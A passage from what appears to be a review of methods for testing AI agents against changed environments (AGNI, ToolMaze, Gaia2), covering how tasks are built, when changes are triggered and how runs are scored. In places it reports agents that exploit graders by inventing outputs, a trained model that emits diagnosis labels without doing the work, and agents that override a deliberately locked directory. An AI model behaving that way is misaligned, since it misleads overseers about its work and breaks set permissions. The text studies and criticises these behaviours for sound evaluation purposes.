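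Their simplest example is an agent that assumes it can write its output to a directory called /workspace. Suppose its task is to count the errors in some log files and save the totals there.

1. **Sample successful runs.** GPT-5.5 attempts the unchanged task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails, because a success rate of zero can't fall any further.
2. **Extract the assumptions.** Another call to the model reads the reference solution and all eight runs, including the failures. It lists what they took for granted, with the evidence for each item and a note of which runs relied on it. Here the list might include that /workspace is writable, that the logs are plain text and that the usual search command is installed.
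3. **Propose ways to break one.** AGNI sorts the assumptions into four kinds: what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do and how the environment responds. The model proposes five changes for each kind that applies, and scores them on how easy they are to build and how much they should alter the agent's behaviour. One proposal is to make /workspace read-only.
4. **Build the change.** The model modifies the environment and writes an adapted solution, which restores write access and then saves the totals. The objective and the standard for success stay the same, and no file may hint at what has changed.
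5. **Run both solutions.** The adapted solution has to pass and the original has to fail. This catches changes that look right on paper. An ordinary read-only setting doesn't stop an administrator account, for example, so if the original script runs as administrator it will still pass, and AGNI will discard the change.
6. **Run the agent again.** GPT-5.5 makes eight attempts at the changed task, and at least one has to succeed.
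7. **Read the new runs.** Every successful run has to show that the agent met the change and adapted to it. AGNI also rejects the change if any run, even a failed one, tries to exploit the grader, for instance by inventing totals to satisfy a check on the file.

The fifth step tests the reference solution and does not replay GPT-5.5's own runs. An agent may have solved the task without relying on the broken assumption, and only the seventh step can reveal that.

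AGNI counts restoring write access to the read-only directory as a successful adaptation, but the pipeline doesn't settle whether the agent is allowed to do this. An administrator may have locked the directory on purpose, and on a company's server, restoring access could break the rules. An evaluator who uses a permission setting as an obstacle should make clear in the environment whether the agent may change it, because otherwise the test rewards agents for overriding restrictions.

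Singh and colleagues ran AGNI on three collections of terminal tasks. For evaluation, they selected 140 pairs of unchanged and changed tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

### Measuring the loss, with and without a warning

Each pair also has a third version, in which a short note at the end of the instruction discloses the change. In the example, the note would state that /workspace is read-only, without suggesting what to do about it. The evaluator can then compare three values of pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. Call them *P*_base for the unchanged task, *P*_novel for the changed task and *P*_disc for the changed task with the note. Singh and colleagues define

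adaptation gap: Δ_adapt = *P*_base − *P*_novel

disclosure gain: Δ_disc = *P*_disc − *P*_novel

recovery fraction: ρ_rec = Δ_disc / Δ_adapt.

On the Endless Terminals set, average pass@1 across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, an adaptation gap of 30.7 percentage points. Disclosure recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, which corresponds to a disclosure gain of about 0.717 × 30.7 = 22.0 points and a success rate of about 75% with the note. The last two figures are approximate because the average of the models' recovered fractions may differ from the fraction computed from their average scores.

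| Model | Unchanged tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |

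The models are listed in order of their success on the unchanged tasks, but the changes alter that order. GPT-5.4-mini scores slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the unchanged tasks, but more than 12 points lower than both with the changes. GPT-OSS-120B also falls from ahead of Grok-4.20 to behind it.

Every model also did worse on the other two sets. Average pass@1 fell from 63.6% on the unchanged tasks to 37.6% on the changed ones in TB-Lite, and from 56.2% to 39.8% in Terminal-Bench 2. The smaller gap on Terminal-Bench 2, 16.5 points, doesn't show that the agents adapted better there, because a model that rarely succeeds has few points to lose. On that set, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1% to 6.9%, losing about 14 points, or two-thirds of its successes. GPT-5.4-mini had twice the gap but lost less than two-fifths of its successes. Reports therefore need to give both success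 rates alongside the gap.

### What disclosure shows about the failures

Disclosing the change helped every model, with recovery fractions from 59.2% to 82.1%. The agents could therefore regain most of the lost successes once they knew what had changed. The rest of the gap came from difficulty acting on that knowledge.

Besides alerting the agent to the change, the note tells it the cause and lets it plan from the start, so these results don't show that the agents simply failed to notice the changes. In the calendar experiments described earlier, telling agents only that the service had been updated barely helped, while giving them the current documentation nearly eliminated the failures. General warnings do work for some models. When Zhu and colleagues used a prompt that warned agents about possible tool failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with temporary, plausible-looking wrong results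 rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7's went from 9.5% to 9.25%.

To see where the undisclosed runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the trajectories by how far the agent had got in handling the change. The labels resemble the stages of the recovery chain from the previous section.

| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
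| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised trouble equally often, but Grok-4.20 fell behind afterward, partly because it repeated approaches that had already failed. It did this at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis, but only 20% of the time when it revised without one. Changes that are easy to handle are probably also easy to diagnose, so diagnosis may not account for all of that difference.

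The comparison is also weakened by a difference in settings, since GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran in a mode without reasoning. Grok-4.20 may therefore have written less text that could show a diagnosis. That can't explain the whole difference, because Grok-4.20 also revised its strategy far less often and passed far less often.

One of AGNI's silent changes shows that an agent can notice a problem and still fail to diagnose it. The task is to count the lines in some log files that contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. The change stores the same text in an encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search reports a count of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the zeros, inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5, generally the stronger model, also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated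 the search, concluded that the words weren't there and submitted zeros. It failed because it never tested another explanation.

### Reasoning effort and training

Singh and colleagues varied how much three models reasoned between commands, and more reasoning helped two of them. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort. An evaluator comparing models should report the effort setting, because it changed GPT-5.4-mini's success rate by more than many of the gaps between models.

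Training on ordinary terminal tasks raised scores without making the model much more adaptable. Reinforcement learning on unchanged tasks raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. The gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Both before and after training, the model succeeded about a fifth as often on changed tasks as on unchanged ones. A method that also trains the model to predict the terminal's output reached 68.7% on unchanged tasks and 26.3% on changed ones, but still left a gap of 42.4 points.

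When half the training tasks were ones AGNI had changed, success on new changed tasks rose to 27.6%, with almost no loss on unchanged tasks. The same pipeline changed the training and test tasks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the kind of change GPT-5.5 invents. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

Asking the model to label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, helped further, and a model trained this way succeeded on 37.9% of changed tasks. The researchers then added a small reward for trying new fixes after a failed command, given only if the model had followed the failure with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of runs with such a step soon after a failure rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But failed commands also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2% of all commands,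 and success on the changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to produce the labels without getting better at the work, so an agent's claim to be diagnosing a problem is weak evidence that it is.

### How much depends on GPT-5.5

All the assumptions came from the reference solutions and GPT-5.5's runs. To check whether the changes also affected the other models, Singh and colleagues matched each model's commands against the tools and files involved. On the changed tasks, models touched the affected component in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, and at most 2.7% of their successes avoided it. An agent can touch a file without relying on what changed in it, so the large drops in success are better evidence that the changes mattered.

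This check can't find assumptions that are missing from the test. An assumption that only Grok-4.20 makes never enters the set, and the other models may have weaknesses that nobody looked for. The choice of GPT-5.5 also affects the comparison between models. The pipeline favours GPT-5.5 by keeping only tasks it solved at least once in both versions, but the changes put it at a disadvantage because they target its habits. The reported scores don't show which effect is larger. Drawing assumptions from the runs of several models would reduce both problems.

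GPT-5.5 is also the judge. Scripts decide whether the old and adapted solutions pass, but GPT-5.5 checks for real adaptation and for exploits, assigns the stage labels, and rates realism. It rated realism without seeing the solutions or the grader, and gave 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using models this way may introduce biases that their checks can't remove.

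Other work suggests what to check by hand. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that automated trajectory analysis could detect whether an agent had relied on a planted falsehood, but could not reliably find the step where it first did so. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) had people audit its diagnostic labels and scoring, using a sample that deliberately included many failures and difficult cases. Such a sample helps find labeling errors, but it can't be used to estimate how common the difficult cases are.

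AGNI's scores also don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the pipeline keeps only changes that make a known solution fail, while most changes on a real computer don't interfere with the task. The scores don't cover mid-run changes either, because every AGNI change is in place before the run starts. The same method of choosing a change works for mid-run changes, but the evaluator also has to control when the change takes effect.

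### Hand-written tests for collaborative agents

People wrote test cases themselves before language models could propose them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output it should produce. They applied these tests to a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver onion soup. Their agents had learned through reinforcement learning to play with simulated human partners.

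The researchers first listed situations that a good player should be able to handle, such as a finished soup left on a counter or a partner who stops moving. They turned these into concrete starting positions and dropped the few where the right response wasn't obvious to a person. They varied irrelevant details, such as where objects lay, because a trained agent's behaviour can depend on them. They also watched the agents play, played with them, and added tests for the weaknesses they found, which is a manual version of what AGNI does with trajectories.

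They rejected using an opponent that searches for situations in which the agent fails. With full control over the partner, such an opponent could make it stand at the delivery counter and block every soup. The agent would then score zero whatever it did, so the task would again be impossible.

None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. More importantly, the test scores sometimes conflicted with the average reward that agents earned with 20 simulated partners. Starting practice games from positions taken from human play improved the test scores but left the average reward unchanged or reduced it, so judging by reward alone would have made this training seem useless or harmful.

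Knott and colleagues checked the tests with a hand-programmed planner that they expected to be robust. It scored 86% on tests of unusual positions and 95% on tests of unusual partners. It also scored 75% on tests meant to require memory of the partner's earlier actions, although it had almost no memory. They took the high scores as a sign that the tests captured reasonable behaviour. The 75% also suggests that an agent could pass many of the memory tests without remembering what its partner had done. Running a deliberately limited agent is an easy way to discover this kind of flaw.

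### Checks before using a change

AGNI's checks leave one requirement mostly implicit, which is that the agent must be able to find out about the change in time. He and colleagues make it explicit. In one of their cases, an airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has saved nothing. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation back before it tells the customer that the change went through. Let *T_E* be the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to contradict the false fact, and *T_S* the step at which it first uses that fact. They accept a case only if some sequence of ordinary actions, using only information available to the agent, gives

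*T_E* < *T_S*.

This condition concerns what the agent could have done, which may differ from what it does in a particular run. In 44 of their runs, the agent relied on the false fact and also saw the contradicting evidence. It saw the evidence before first using the fact in 17 of those runs and afterward in the other 27. Only those 17 runs show agents disregarding evidence they already had.

The table applies the full set of checks to the flight task.

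| Check | How to carry it out | In the flight task |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the standard of success stay the same | Compare the instruction and the grader before and after the change | The user still wants the cheapest direct flight, and the grader uses the fares at the time of purchase |
| The old solution fails | Replay the actions of a successful clean run | Buying the morning flight still passes at £128, so the evaluator rejects that change, but it fails at £142 |
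| Another solution works | Run an adapted script, then look for at least one success by a real agent | A script that rereads the fares and buys the midday flight passes |
| The agent can find the evidence in time | Look for a normal action that reveals the change before the agent relies on the old fact | Reopening the results page before paying shows £142 |
| The change affects what agents actually do | Count the sampled runs that meet it, for every model under test | Agents that search by fare see the morning flight first and plan to buy it |
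| Passing requires the intended ability | Run deliberately limited agents and read the successful runs for exploits | An agent that always buys the midday flight would pass, so a second version should make the evening flight cheapest |
| The change could happen in practice | Ask people who know the setting, or find a recorded case | Fares often rise between a search and a purchase |

Replaying two scripts is much less work than sampling agents and reading their runs, so it makes sense to do that first. It is also worth recording why each rejected change failed. AGNI keeps this record and gives it to the model when it proposes further changes for the same task.

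## Introducing the change during a run and scoring recovery

In the flight task, the same fare rise tests three different things depending on when it happens.

| When the morning fare rises to £142 | What the agent has seen | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Only £142 | Whether the agent compares fares correctly |
| After the search, before the payment | £120, which is now stale | Whether it looks again before paying and changes its choice |
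| After the payment | £120, which it has already paid | Whether it leaves a correct purchase alone |

In the last case the new fare is irrelevant, and an agent that cancels and rebooks makes things worse. To test whether the agent checks its finished booking, an evaluator needs a different change, such as the airline moving the flight to Saturday, which the agent can discover by opening the booking.

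### Triggering the change by time, step or action

Suppose the evaluator raises the fare 60 seconds into the run. A fast agent may have paid by then, and a slow one may not have searched yet, so the two take different tests. Raising the fare after a fixed number of steps has the same problem, because one agent may reach the results page in three steps and another in ten.

Tying the change to the agent's action avoids this. The site can raise the fare as soon as it has first sent the results page, so every agent that searches has £120 in its context when the fare changes. The evaluator still has to choose the action carefully. If the fare rose when the agent opened the payment form, an agent that had reread the fares one step earlier would still buy the wrong flight, because the form shows no price.

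Some triggers also determine which agents encounter the change. In the grid-world game by Aryan and colleagues, standing still for too long disables the key, but a special tile that opens the door then appears elsewhere, so the agent can still reach the goal. An agent that keeps moving never encounters this change, so recovery results from the game would cover only agents that stand still too long.

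A clock is the right trigger when speed is part of the task. In Gaia2, a simulated smartphone built by Froger and colleagues, time keeps passing while the model generates its answer. Events can occur at a set time, at a set interval after another event, or once some condition holds. One group of tasks has deadlines, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied within three minutes. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort passed none of these, but it passed 34.4% when its answers took no simulated time. The model is from 2025 and its scores are dated, but they show why a clock is a poor trigger for measuring whether an agent notices a change. From the 0% score alone, we couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the tasks or was too slow.

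### Placing the change near the middle of a plan

In *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response*, Siddiqui, Islam and Noor (2026) offer a simple rule for when to introduce a change in a long task. They used a conventional planning program, not a language model, to schedule rescue teams, buses and relief supplies. For each of 49 flood scenarios that the program had solved, they picked a random action near the midpoint of its plan and introduced a surprise when that action was due to start. By then the program had committed to much of the plan, but enough remained for the surprise to require real replanning.

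The surprise was either a blocked road or a larger number of people to evacuate. Before blocking a road, the researchers checked that every flooded area would still have a route to at least one safe area. One scenario failed this check, so they increased the number of evacuees there instead, resulting in 24 blocked roads and 25 increases. The program found a new plan in all 49 cases.

The check ensures that recovery is possible, but not that it is necessary. Siddiqui and colleagues did not require that the rest of the plan use the blocked road. Half of the blockages lengthened the whole operation by 0.9% or less, so some may hardly have mattered. Replaying the rest of the old plan would have shown which ones mattered. The perfect record also isn't evidence that the program can notice a change, because the researchers gave it the updated situation and asked for a new plan.

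A language-model agent often has no complete plan to divide in two. An evaluator can instead read several successful clean runs, find an action that nearly all of them take around the middle, and use that action to trigger the change.

The timing of the change also affects the difficulty. In the flood study, replanning was faster when fewer actions remained. A late change leaves less to replan, but it can also leave the agent too few steps to repair the damage, especially if the evaluator based the step limit on runs without a change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* addresses this by setting budgets that cover checking and correction but not rediscovering the whole environment.

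### How much the agent finds out, and for how long the change lasts

An error message saves the agent from having to discover that something is wrong. Gaia2 lets the evaluator adjust how much of this kind of help the agent gets. At the lowest setting, the agent receives notices only of the user's messages. At the default setting, it also receives notices of new emails, cancelled rides and changes to its orders, but not of new products or discount codes. At the highest setting, it receives notices of everything. Running the same event with and without a notice would show how many failures happen because the agent didn't check for changes.

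The right response depends on how long the change lasts. If the fares page fails to load once, an agent booking a flight should try again. Trying again won't help if the midday flight has sold out, so the agent needs to find another flight. The agent often can't tell which situation it is in from the first failure alone.

Zhu and colleagues built the ToolMaze benchmark to vary these two properties separately. Each of its 400 tasks has five versions, one without faults and one for each of four kinds of fault.

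| Fault | What the tool returns | Right response | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | An error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", once | Try again | 81.4% |
| Permanent error | An error such as "Tool Permanently Removed", every time | Take another route, or stop if there is none | 38.1% |
| Temporary silent fault | A well-formed but wrong answer, once | Notice it and try again | 27.7% |
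| Permanent silent fault | A well-formed but wrong answer, every time | Notice it, then take another route or stop | 17.6% |

The recovery rates are averages over nine models, all prompted with a warning that tools might fail. Even so, the models recovered from temporary errors about three times as often as from temporary silent faults. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, partly because the models did badly even when they got an error message.

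The model that generated the silent faults was told to make each one detectable by common sense, such as a negative price, Tokyo's weather in place of Beijing's, or a total of ten items above a list of two. The agents mostly carried on with these answers, which makes the low recovery rates more worrying. ToolMaze does not cover cases like the flight task, where £120 and £142 are equally believable and an agent can detect the change only by checking again.

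### How ToolMaze builds its tasks

Each task starts as a graph of tool calls, with an arrow from one call to another that needs its output. To give Apple's share price in euros, for instance, an agent has to look up the price before it can convert the currency. The construction has four steps:

1. A language model assembles the graph from a collection of 270 simulated tools, and a second model checks that the data passed between them makes sense.
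2. The pipeline lists every valid sequence of calls, including those that replace a tool with an equivalent one.
3. A model writes a natural-sounding user request for the graph.
4. Another model reconstructs the graph from the request alone. If the two graphs differ, the pipeline drops the task.

A quarter of the tasks are simple chains with no substitutes, so each has only one valid path. In another quarter, the agent can replace a failed step directly. The third quarter has alternative routes of several tools each. The last quarter combines several such choices in one task, and these tasks have six valid paths on average.

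Because the researchers list the solutions in advance, they know the fewest calls that could finish the task after a fault and can measure how many calls an agent wastes. The list omits any solution that relies on a substitute they didn't record. Recording every substitute is manageable with simulated tools but would be hard on the open web.

The fault affects whichever of several interchangeable tools the agent calls first, and the others then work normally. In the combined tasks, each branch can have its own fault. Every model gets the same faulty reply for a given task and fault type, so differences in the replies can't explain differences in the scores.

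GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the tasks and were also among the models tested. Tasks written by a model may suit that model's habits, although the published results don't show whether this happened.

### Three ways to score a run

For a set of *N* runs with the same kind of fault, let *s_i* be 1 if run *i* completes the task, *m_i* be 1 if the agent met the fault, and *r_i* be 1 if it responded with a valid recovery. All three are otherwise 0. The first two scores are

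task success rate = (1/*N*) Σ *s_i*

recovery rate = Σ *m_i* *r_i* / Σ *m_i*.

A valid recovery means retrying after a temporary fault, taking another path, or stopping when no path is left. Zhu and colleagues judge recovery separately from the final result, because an agent can get past the fault and then fail for another reason.

The third score measures wasted effort. Let *c_i* be the number of tool calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run, and *c*\**_i* the smallest number that would have been enough. The cost of a run that met the fault is

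*C_i* = 1 − *s_i* · *c*\**_i* / max(*c_i*, *c*\**_i*),

and the recovery cost for the whole set is

recovery cost = (1/*N*) Σ *m_i* *C_i*.

An agent that finishes in six calls when three would have been enough gets a penalty of 0.5. A failed run gets a penalty of 1, however short it was.

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of a task with a fault in it.

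| | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Met the fault | 60 | 15 |
| Never met the fault | 40 | 30 |
| All runs | 100 | 45 |

The task success rate is 45%, but the recovery rate is 15/60, or 25%. Two-thirds of the successes came from runs with nothing to recover from, perhaps because the agent took a route that avoided the fault or skipped a step that the grader didn't check. Reporting only the 45% would credit the agent with robustness that most of its successful runs didn't test.

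The published formula for recovery cost counts a run that never met the fault as a recovery with no wasted effort, so an agent that gives up early looks efficient. With the same numbers, if each of the 15 recoveries took twice the necessary calls, the total cost is 15 × 0.5 + 45 × 1 = 52.5. The formula divides this by all 100 runs to get 0.525, but dividing by only the 60 runs that met the fault gives 0.875.

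How often an agent meets the fault affects the real results. On tasks where the agent could replace a failed step directly, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a recovery cost of 0.51 with temporary silent faults, and GLM-5.1 had 0.79. Their recovery rates imply that Qwen met the fault in about 62 of 100 runs and GLM in about 95. Dividing each model's cost by the share of its runs that met the fault gives about 0.83 for both.

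### Comparing recovery rates across agents

The recovery rate avoids this problem by leaving out runs that never reached the fault, but which runs reach it depends partly on the agent. Two agents' recovery rates can therefore describe different sets of tasks. A weak agent may fail the harder tasks before it reaches the fault, so that its recovery rate covers mostly easy ones.

In ToolMaze, when errors were permanent, the tasks allowed direct replacement, and there was no warning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B had a recovery rate of 56.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of 50.0%. Yet Sonnet completed 55% of the tasks and Qwen only 39%. The percentages imply that Qwen encountered the fault in about 60 of its 100 runs and recovered in 34, while Sonnet encountered it in about 94 and recovered in 47. The recovery rates don't show whether Qwen is better at recovering or the 34 additional runs in which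 Sonnet faced a fault were harder.

Reporting the share of runs that reached the fault at least makes the problem visible. An evaluator can also compare the two agents only on tasks where both reached it, though this leaves out tasks where one of them didn't get that far. A better solution is to design the test so that the fault occurs at an early step that no successful run can avoid.

Starting every agent from the same saved point, just before the fault, would make the runs match exactly. But it would give agents a history they didn't produce, and in the calendar experiments a tidy history made agents more careful.

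### The effect of a warning

Besides mentioning tool failures in the warning, Zhu and colleagues told agents to check that results were coherent and to stop and report if no approach worked. They also noted that some sub-tasks might have more than one solution. The table gives the task success rate with the standard prompt, then with the warning.

| Model | No faults | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary silent fault | Permanent silent fault |
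|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 → 75.5% | 27.0 → 39.5% | 5.8 → 27.8% | 6.0 → 25.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0 → 66.3% | 32.5 → 37.0% | 8.0 → 14.8% | 8.5 → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8 → 65.3% | 30.0 → 42.5% | 6.8 → 43.3% | 9.0 → 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0 → 71.3% | 34.8 → 46.8% | 12.0 → 25.5% | 9.8 → 19.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5 → 44.3% | 22.8 → 25.3% | 9.5 → 9.3% | 7.3 → 9.0% |

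Averaged over the four kinds of fault, the warning raised Sonnet's success from 21.9% to 42.0% and Gemini's from 26.4% to 46.3%. With temporary errors, it brought Sonnet within two points of its score without faults. The paper's abstract calls replanning a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting", but these results contradict the part about prompting. The main text calls prompting a partial remedy, which is much more accurate, since Gemini with the warning was still 25 points below its score without faults.

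Part of the gain came from following instructions rather than from better replanning. When a chain has no substitutes and one of its tools fails permanently, the right response is to stop and report, and the warning included that instruction. In those cases, Gemini's success rose from 9% to 60%, which accounts for all of its improvement with permanent errors. On the tasks that had a way around the fault, its average success was 37.0% before the warning and 36.7% after it.

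That explanation doesn't work for temporary silent faults, where the agent had to notice a bad answer and try again. Gemini gained 36.5 points on these faults, and about three-quarters of that gain came from tasks with substitutes. The warning made Gemini far more likely to question an answer, but no better at finding another route after a permanent error.

The evidence on scaling is more limited because it comes from six open-weight models, from several developers, that differ in much besides size. Across these models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 points higher without faults, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. For comparison, the warning raised Sonnet's average recovery rate by about 22 points.

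A developer can leave such a warning in the prompt permanently, whereas a reminder has to arrive at the right moment. The evaluator should then test the agent with the same prompt its users will get, and include clean runs, because an agent that distrusts good results may waste calls or abandon tasks it could have finished.

### Changes that keep coming

The fare in the flight task changes only once. A single change is the easiest kind to interpret, because the evaluator knows what the agent had already seen and can compare its behaviour before and after the change. Real environments often keep changing, and an agent that copes with one change may lose track after several.

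In one version of Gaia2's tasks, tools fail at random or change their interfaces, and irrelevant messages arrive throughout the run. Froger and colleagues varied how often these disturbances occurred. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 31.2% of the tasks with no disturbances, 35.0% with a few, 23.8% at the default frequency and 8.1% at the highest. The small initial rise is probably due to chance, but the later fall is too large to be. These scores show how much disturbance the agent tolerates, but not which disturbance caused a given failure.

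*MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a set of robot tasks, is better suited to finding the cause. It turns each of 99 task descriptions into a clean version and up to four disturbed ones. In the disturbed versions, the instructions change partway through, the robot's skills sometimes fail, the robot has to suspend one goal for another, or several of these happen in the same run. An evaluator can then see whether an agent that handles each disturbance separately also handles them together.

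Gaia2's Adaptability tasks contain a more specific change. After the agent does what the user asked and sends the user a message, something happens in response, such as a friend proposing another time. The standard procedure checks the first half of the run and introduces the change only if the agent has made no mistakes. An agent that fails the first half never encounters the change, but its run still counts in the score. GPT-5 at high effort passed 40.4% of these tasks. Like the 45% in the invented example, this is a task success rate, and it doesn't separate failures to adapt from failures before the change.

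*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and still found Adaptability harder than searching or carrying out plain instructions. It counted a task as solved if any of three runs passed, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. This is also a generous measure of robustness, because an agent that usually fails to adapt can still get credit.

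Gaia2's grader compares the agent's changes to the environment with a reference list and requires the number of changes to match, so an agent fails if it makes a wrong calendar entry and then corrects it. Froger and colleagues defend this rule on safety grounds because it separates agents that act correctly the first time from those that have to repair a mistake. Caciolai and colleagues object that it penalises harmless corrections and exaggerates the failure rate.

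Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the action, since a wrong calendar entry is easy to fix but a wrong email is not. The model that succeeded in the calendar experiments by reading back every write and correcting it would have failed most of its tasks under Gaia2's rule. An evaluator who wants to measure recovery should record separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it did something wrong on the way.

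*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game that changes almost constantly. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, and it sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. Every 25 steps, the conditions shift, which can change how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game can move the agent to another place. Every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities change, so that it slips more often or uses more energy to look around. Dangerous tiles also spread from step to step.

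| Model | Success, 6 × 6 grid | Average steps in successful games | Success, 10 × 10 grid | Average steps in successful games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 43 | 38% | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 35 | 26% | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 31 | 32% | 53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 23 | 30% | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 110 | 0% | – |

These results are hard to read as measures of adaptation because an agent can succeed by finishing quickly. GPT-5 mini's successful games on the small grid lasted 23 steps on average, so many of them must have ended before the first scheduled shift at step 25. For the four models that regularly succeeded, the average successful game was always shorter than the 100 steps needed for the agent's abilities to change.

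An agent that adapts well can also fail to find a third key through bad luck. By default the map has only two ordinary keys, and the third has to come from a hidden cell or from a special tile that yields a key at most half the time.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one disturbance at a time and report that some disturbances helped. GPT-5.2, for instance, did almost perfectly when the game moved it to a new place every ten steps. Such moves could help exploration, but each result comes from five games, which is too few to establish this because a single game changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

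A test of continuing change works better if the task can't end before the changes arrive. The production-supervisor task described earlier lasts for a fixed number of decisions, so every agent that stays to the end faces the new rule, and the researchers can compare its scores just before the change, just after it and at the end. If a task has to end when the agent succeeds, the evaluator can count the changes in each run and report the success rate for each count. Longer runs include more changes and are often harder to begin with, so this breakdown won't isolate the effect of the changes, but it will show how many successful runs included a change.

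### When the change makes the task impossible

Suppose the airline withdraws all direct flights to Lisbon after the search. No purchase can now satisfy the user, so recovery means correctly reporting this.

Reporting a problem isn't enough, because the agent may already have done damage. An agent that buys a connecting flight and then explains that there were no direct ones has still spent the user's money on something the user didn't want. ToolMaze's scoring accounts for this. In one case, a date-conversion tool keeps returning corrupted data. The agent recognises the corruption but fails the run because it goes on to call a later tool that it should not have used after the failure.

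The agent should also finish whatever is still possible. In Gaia2's tasks with impossible or contradictory requests, the agent is supposed to complete the clear steps and then tell the user about the rest. If the user had also asked for a hotel with free cancellation in case the flight fell through, the agent should still book the hotel. Gaia2's prompt explicitly instructs the agent to report such problems, which makes the expected behaviour clear but also reminds the agent to look for them.

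The main danger is rewarding agents that give up too easily. In ToolMaze, a quarter of the tasks with permanent errors are chains where stopping is correct. An agent that worked normally until the first permanent error and then stopped could score 25% on these tasks without finding another route. With the standard prompt, MiniMax-M2.7 scored lower, at 22.8%, and all three Qwen models scored below 20%.

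To catch this, the evaluator can pair each impossible task with a solvable one that looks the same at first. In the impossible version of the flight task, the airline has withdrawn every direct flight. In the solvable version, the first page of results shows no direct flights, but the second page lists one at £135. An agent that stops after the first page passes the impossible version and fails the solvable one. An agent that never gives up passes the solvable version but fails the impossible one, perhaps by buying a connecting flight.

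The evaluator should report results for the two versions separately, because a combined score would hide the difference. For the impossible version, the results should include how often the agent reported the right reason and how often it took a harmful action first. For the solvable version, they should include the success rate and the share of runs in which the agent wrongly declared the task impossible.

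## Separating the effect of the change from chance

Suppose an agent buys the right flight in a clean run and the wrong one after the morning fare rises to £142. Language models behave differently from run to run, so the agent might also have bought the wrong flight in a second clean run. With only one run of each kind, an evaluator can't tell whether the fare rise caused the failure, however carefully they chose and timed it.

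### What a single pair of runs can show

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task whether or not the fare changes. If its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds on the clean run and fails on the perturbed one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over 100 such tasks, the change would seem to have caused about 16 failures, although it caused none. The agent would also fail the clean run and succeed on the perturbed one in about 16 other tasks, but an evaluator looking for damage could easily overlook those.

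An agent's results on individual tasks can change by chance even when its total score stays the same. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 computer tasks twice under identical conditions. It passed 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks (about 48) had a different outcome, half changing from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

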